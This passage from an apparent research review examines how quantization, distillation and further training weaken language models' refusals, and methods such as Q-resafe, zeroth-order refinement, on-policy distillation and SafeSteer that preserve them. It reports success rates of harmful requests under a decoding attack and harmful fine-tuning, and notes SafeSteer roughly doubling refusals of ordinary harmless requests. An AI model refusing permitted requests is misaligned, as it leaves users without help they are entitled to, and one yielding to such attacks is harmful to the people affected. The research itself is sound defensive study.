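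Chen and colleagues also tested AWQ, which involves no further training. Under an attack that varies how the program picks each token, the AWQ version complied with 42.4% of requests and the original with 29.8%, a rise of about 13 points. Because of this attack, the 42.4% is not comparable with the figures in the table.

Chen and colleagues' repair, Q-resafe, applies safety training to the quantized copy. It uses the original model to build a set of preferred replies and trains the copy to favour them, changing only the weights that matter most for safety to limit the damage to ability. They report that this returned refusals to about their original level with little loss of usefulness. Wee and colleagues object that the method needs extra data and that storing some weights at higher precision reduces the saving from compression.

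### Preparing the original to withstand rounding

A developer who releases an open model can't control how others compress it, but may be able to make its refusals more robust beforehand. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, tried to do this with zeroth-order optimization, which estimates how to change the weights without calculating a gradient. At each step the program adds a small random disturbance v, scaled by β, to the weights θ and subtracts the same disturbance from a second copy. It then compares the two losses:

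g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β · v

and moves the weights against g, towards the better copy.

Because every comparison uses disturbed weights, the method lowers the average loss around the current weights, not just the loss at those weights. Suppose model A has a safety loss of 0.1, which rises to 1.5 when its weights are disturbed, while model B's loss rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Model A has the lower loss under ordinary training, but model B does when the loss is averaged over disturbed copies. For small random disturbances of size ρ, the average rise in loss is approximately ½ρ² times the total curvature of the loss. The method therefore tends to move the weights towards flat regions, where small changes in the weights have little effect on the loss.

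Zeroth-order training is slow, so Liu and colleagues first gave Llama 3 8B 100 steps of ordinary safety training. They then rounded or disturbed one layer at a time to find the layers where these changes affected safety most, and applied the zeroth-order steps only to those layers. When they chose layers using Wanda's pruning scores instead, they got a different set, and refining it worked less well against rounding. The refinement took about two and a half minutes, 13% as long as the ordinary training, and used a third as much memory.

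They sent the model requests from HarmBench and scored the replies in three ways. The table shows the average of the three scores for harmful replies. Ability is average accuracy on 11 standard tasks.

| | Before | After ordinary safety training | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, full precision (%) | 10.8 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Harmful replies, 4-bit weights (%) | 20.7 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
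| Harmful replies, 4-bit weights and activations (%) | 34.7 | 23.8 | 19.1 |
| Ability, full precision (%) | 67.8 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| Ability, 4-bit weights (%) | 65.3 | 62.7 | 62.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. With 4-bit weights, it accounted for 10.4 of the 11.9 points. Further safety training may have helped by widening the margins of refusals, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure margins.

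The refinement probably helped a little too. It reduced harmful replies by 1.5 and 4.7 points in the two quantized copies. Each drop is within the noise for 300 requests, but harmful replies also fell under most of the other disturbances tested. Ten zeroth-order steps also gave lower rates of harmful replies than ten more steps of ordinary training, so the gain didn't come only from training for longer.

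With refusals protected, the final 4-bit copy scored 3.1 points lower on ability than a 4-bit copy of the original model, and nearly all of that loss also came from the ordinary safety training. If "lost first" means declining most relative to ability, the training moved refusals later in the order partly by lowering ability.

### Teaching safety during distillation

Training a student model only on its teacher's text doesn't show it how the teacher would respond to the student's own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the replies and is trained to match the probabilities the teacher assigns at each token. If the student starts to comply with a harmful request, the training corrects it at that point. Ordinary safety training rarely includes replies that start this way, which Qi and colleagues gave as a reason for shallow refusals.

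The usual loss also changes direction. With pᵢ for the student's probability and qᵢ for the teacher's, it is

L = Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

In the earlier example, the teacher begins with a refusal 98% of the time and the student 50%. Reversing the loss raises it from about 0.6 to about 1.27, because the reversed version penalises the student more heavily for giving probability to something the teacher almost never does.

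Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used this method with SafeLM 1.7B as the teacher. SafeLM learned about safety throughout pretraining, from web text that its developers had rewritten to be safe or turned into refusals. Its refusals are robust, but its general ability is low. The students were ordinary models with 1.7, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their training loss was weighted 70% towards imitating the teacher and 30% towards learning from normal instructions.

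Shang and colleagues tested how robust the refusals were by training each model further on school mathematics. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after that training, averaged over four tests. All the models have 1.7 billion parameters.

| Safety training | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 0.2 → 0.8 | 27.4 |
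| Ordinary safety training | 2.6 → 14.2 | 48.0 |
| Learning from SafeLM's own replies | 0.3 → 15.5 | 46.5 |
| On-policy, from a teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.8 → 15.8 | 48.1 |
| On-policy, from SafeLM | 0.2 → 5.2 | 48.2 |

The four students had the same number of weights, and all rarely complied with harmful requests before the mathematics training, but one kept far more of its refusals afterwards. Capacity can't explain that difference. Neither the safe teacher nor on-policy training was enough on its own to preserve the refusals.

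The benefit was smaller in larger students from another model family, which divide text into tokens differently from the teacher. In the 3-billion-parameter student, 11.6% of harmful requests succeeded after mathematics training, compared with 18.7% after ordinary safety training. In the 8-billion-parameter student, the rates were 11.9% and 16.7%. The 1.7-billion-parameter student's advantage disappeared when at least a fifth of the further training data was harmful.

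Shang and colleagues leave pruning and quantization to future work. Robustness to further training may not carry over to quantization, because further training moves the weights in a direction that helps with new data, whereas rounding errors are not directed at any goal. Their student models were also at least as large as the teacher. The results show that safety training can make refusals harder to remove at a given size, but not that refusals would survive a reduction in size.

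### Confining the change to a few words

Training on refusals can reduce ability because it alters the probabilities of every token. Li, An and colleagues (2026) restricted the change to 50 tokens in *SafeSteer*. Their teacher is a copy of the student with the refusal direction added to its activations, which makes it refuse almost everything. To choose the tokens, they let this copy refuse harmless requests and counted which tokens it favoured much more than the unaltered model did. These included words for refusing, such as "sorry", and words for the reasons, such as "illegal". The student then wrote replies to 100 harmful requests, and the reversed loss covered only those 50 tokens.

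| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) | Average ability (%) | Ordinary requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.9 → 0.9 | 71.7 → 71.4 | 2.2 → 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6 → 1.5 | 68.9 → 69.2 | 1.4 → 2.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 → 4.1 | 63.6 → 62.9 | 2.1 → 2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8 → 3.5 | 63.6 → 63.2 | 1.6 → 1.2 |

The Qwen models got better at refusing harmful requests with almost no loss of ability. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from about 18 to 32 of 805 in Qwen3 4B and from 11 to 22 in Qwen2.5 7B. Li and colleagues don't consider this over-refusal, and their phrase search could have counted some helpful answers as refusals because they contained a word such as "illegal". But the requests were ordinary, so the test couldn't measure how the models handle harmless requests that sound dangerous, where over-refusal is most likely.

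The ability scores in the table come from runs in which the model always picked its most likely token. When the model instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, SafeSteer lowered the mathematics score of Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the four models, from 35.4% to 23.8%, a substantial loss that does not appear in the main results.

The choice of tokens was also critical: the method changes only a few probabilities, but a poor choice can remove most of the behaviour the method is meant to strengthen. When Li and colleagues chose tokens using replies from the unaltered Llama 3 8B, most were line breaks and other formatting. Training on them raised the success rate of harmful requests on one test from 1% to 75%.

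SafeSteer shows that refusals and ability can be partly separable at a fixed model size. This matters for smaller models because strengthening refusals need not use much of the capacity that other abilities depend on. SafeSteer doesn't compress models, though, and its result would be more useful for compression if the separation survived rounding.

### What these studies measured

Most of this research tests whether a method keeps a model from helping with harmful requests without making it much less capable. For each study, the table lists the disturbance tested and the main measures of other aligned behaviours.

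| Study | Disturbance | Other aligned behaviours measured |
|---|---|---|
| Wee and colleagues | 4-bit weights and activations | Knowledge of ethics, bias and privacy |
| Tan and colleagues | Harmful further training, then mostly 8-bit rounding | None |
| Chen and colleagues | 4- and 8-bit rounding | None |
| Liu and colleagues | 4-bit rounding and random noise | None |
| Shang and colleagues | Further training | None |
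| Li and colleagues | None | Refusal of ordinary harmless requests |

None of the six includes calibration, honesty or the instruction hierarchy among its main measures. This matters because a method could protect refusals by making the model more cautious about everything. Such a model would do well on harmful requests and on multiple-choice tests of ability, where it can't decline to answer. It might also decline more factual questions, which could look like greater honesty.

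The earlier comparisons of OpenAI's two small models, and of a small Gemma model with and without reasoning, suggest that training could make small models better at abstaining and at ranking instructions. Neither comparison shows whether the improvement would survive compression, or whether it would make refusals or ethical judgement worse.

### Protecting one behaviour and setting an order

A method protects a behaviour if the compressed copy keeps more of it than it would without the method. Controlling the order in which behaviours are lost is harder, because a developer would have to be able to choose, for example, that calibration outlasts refusals in one model and the reverse in another, and get the chosen order at several levels of compression.

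The six studies provide good evidence that training can protect aligned behaviour, at least refusals in models of up to 9 billion parameters. The best evidence about the order of loss is narrower. Wee and colleagues changed how much safety knowledge fell relative to general knowledge, and Tan and colleagues made refusals rise while ability fell. Both results show that the training objective can change how much one thing is lost relative to another. Neither study varied the objective's weights on several aligned behaviours to see whether the order in which they were lost changed to match.

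The allocation model predicts that strengthening one behaviour will weaken others once capacity is short. The evidence so far is mixed. Ethics fell in Llama 2 when offensiveness improved, and safety training made Llama 3 8B less capable. But when von Rad and colleagues improved a pruned model's reasoning by using a different calibration set, its knowledge score rose too. Compression methods may waste enough capacity that a better objective can improve several behaviours at once. In that case the trade-off would appear only under heavier compression, when no spare capacity is left.

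Nested models would allow a more direct attempt to set the order. In a nested model, part of the network also works on its own as a smaller model, and training adds up the losses at every size:

L = Σ (weight for size s) × (loss of the version of size s)

A developer could give each behaviour a different training weight at each size. In the earlier linear example, a version with room for two behaviours would keep truthfulness and refusals. Doubling calibration's weight in that version alone would raise calibration's product to 6, so it would be kept instead of refusals. But the versions share parameters, so changing what the smallest one keeps could also affect the larger ones. The smallest version would also need testing again after quantization, because training it to work with fewer parameters doesn't prepare it for rounding errors.
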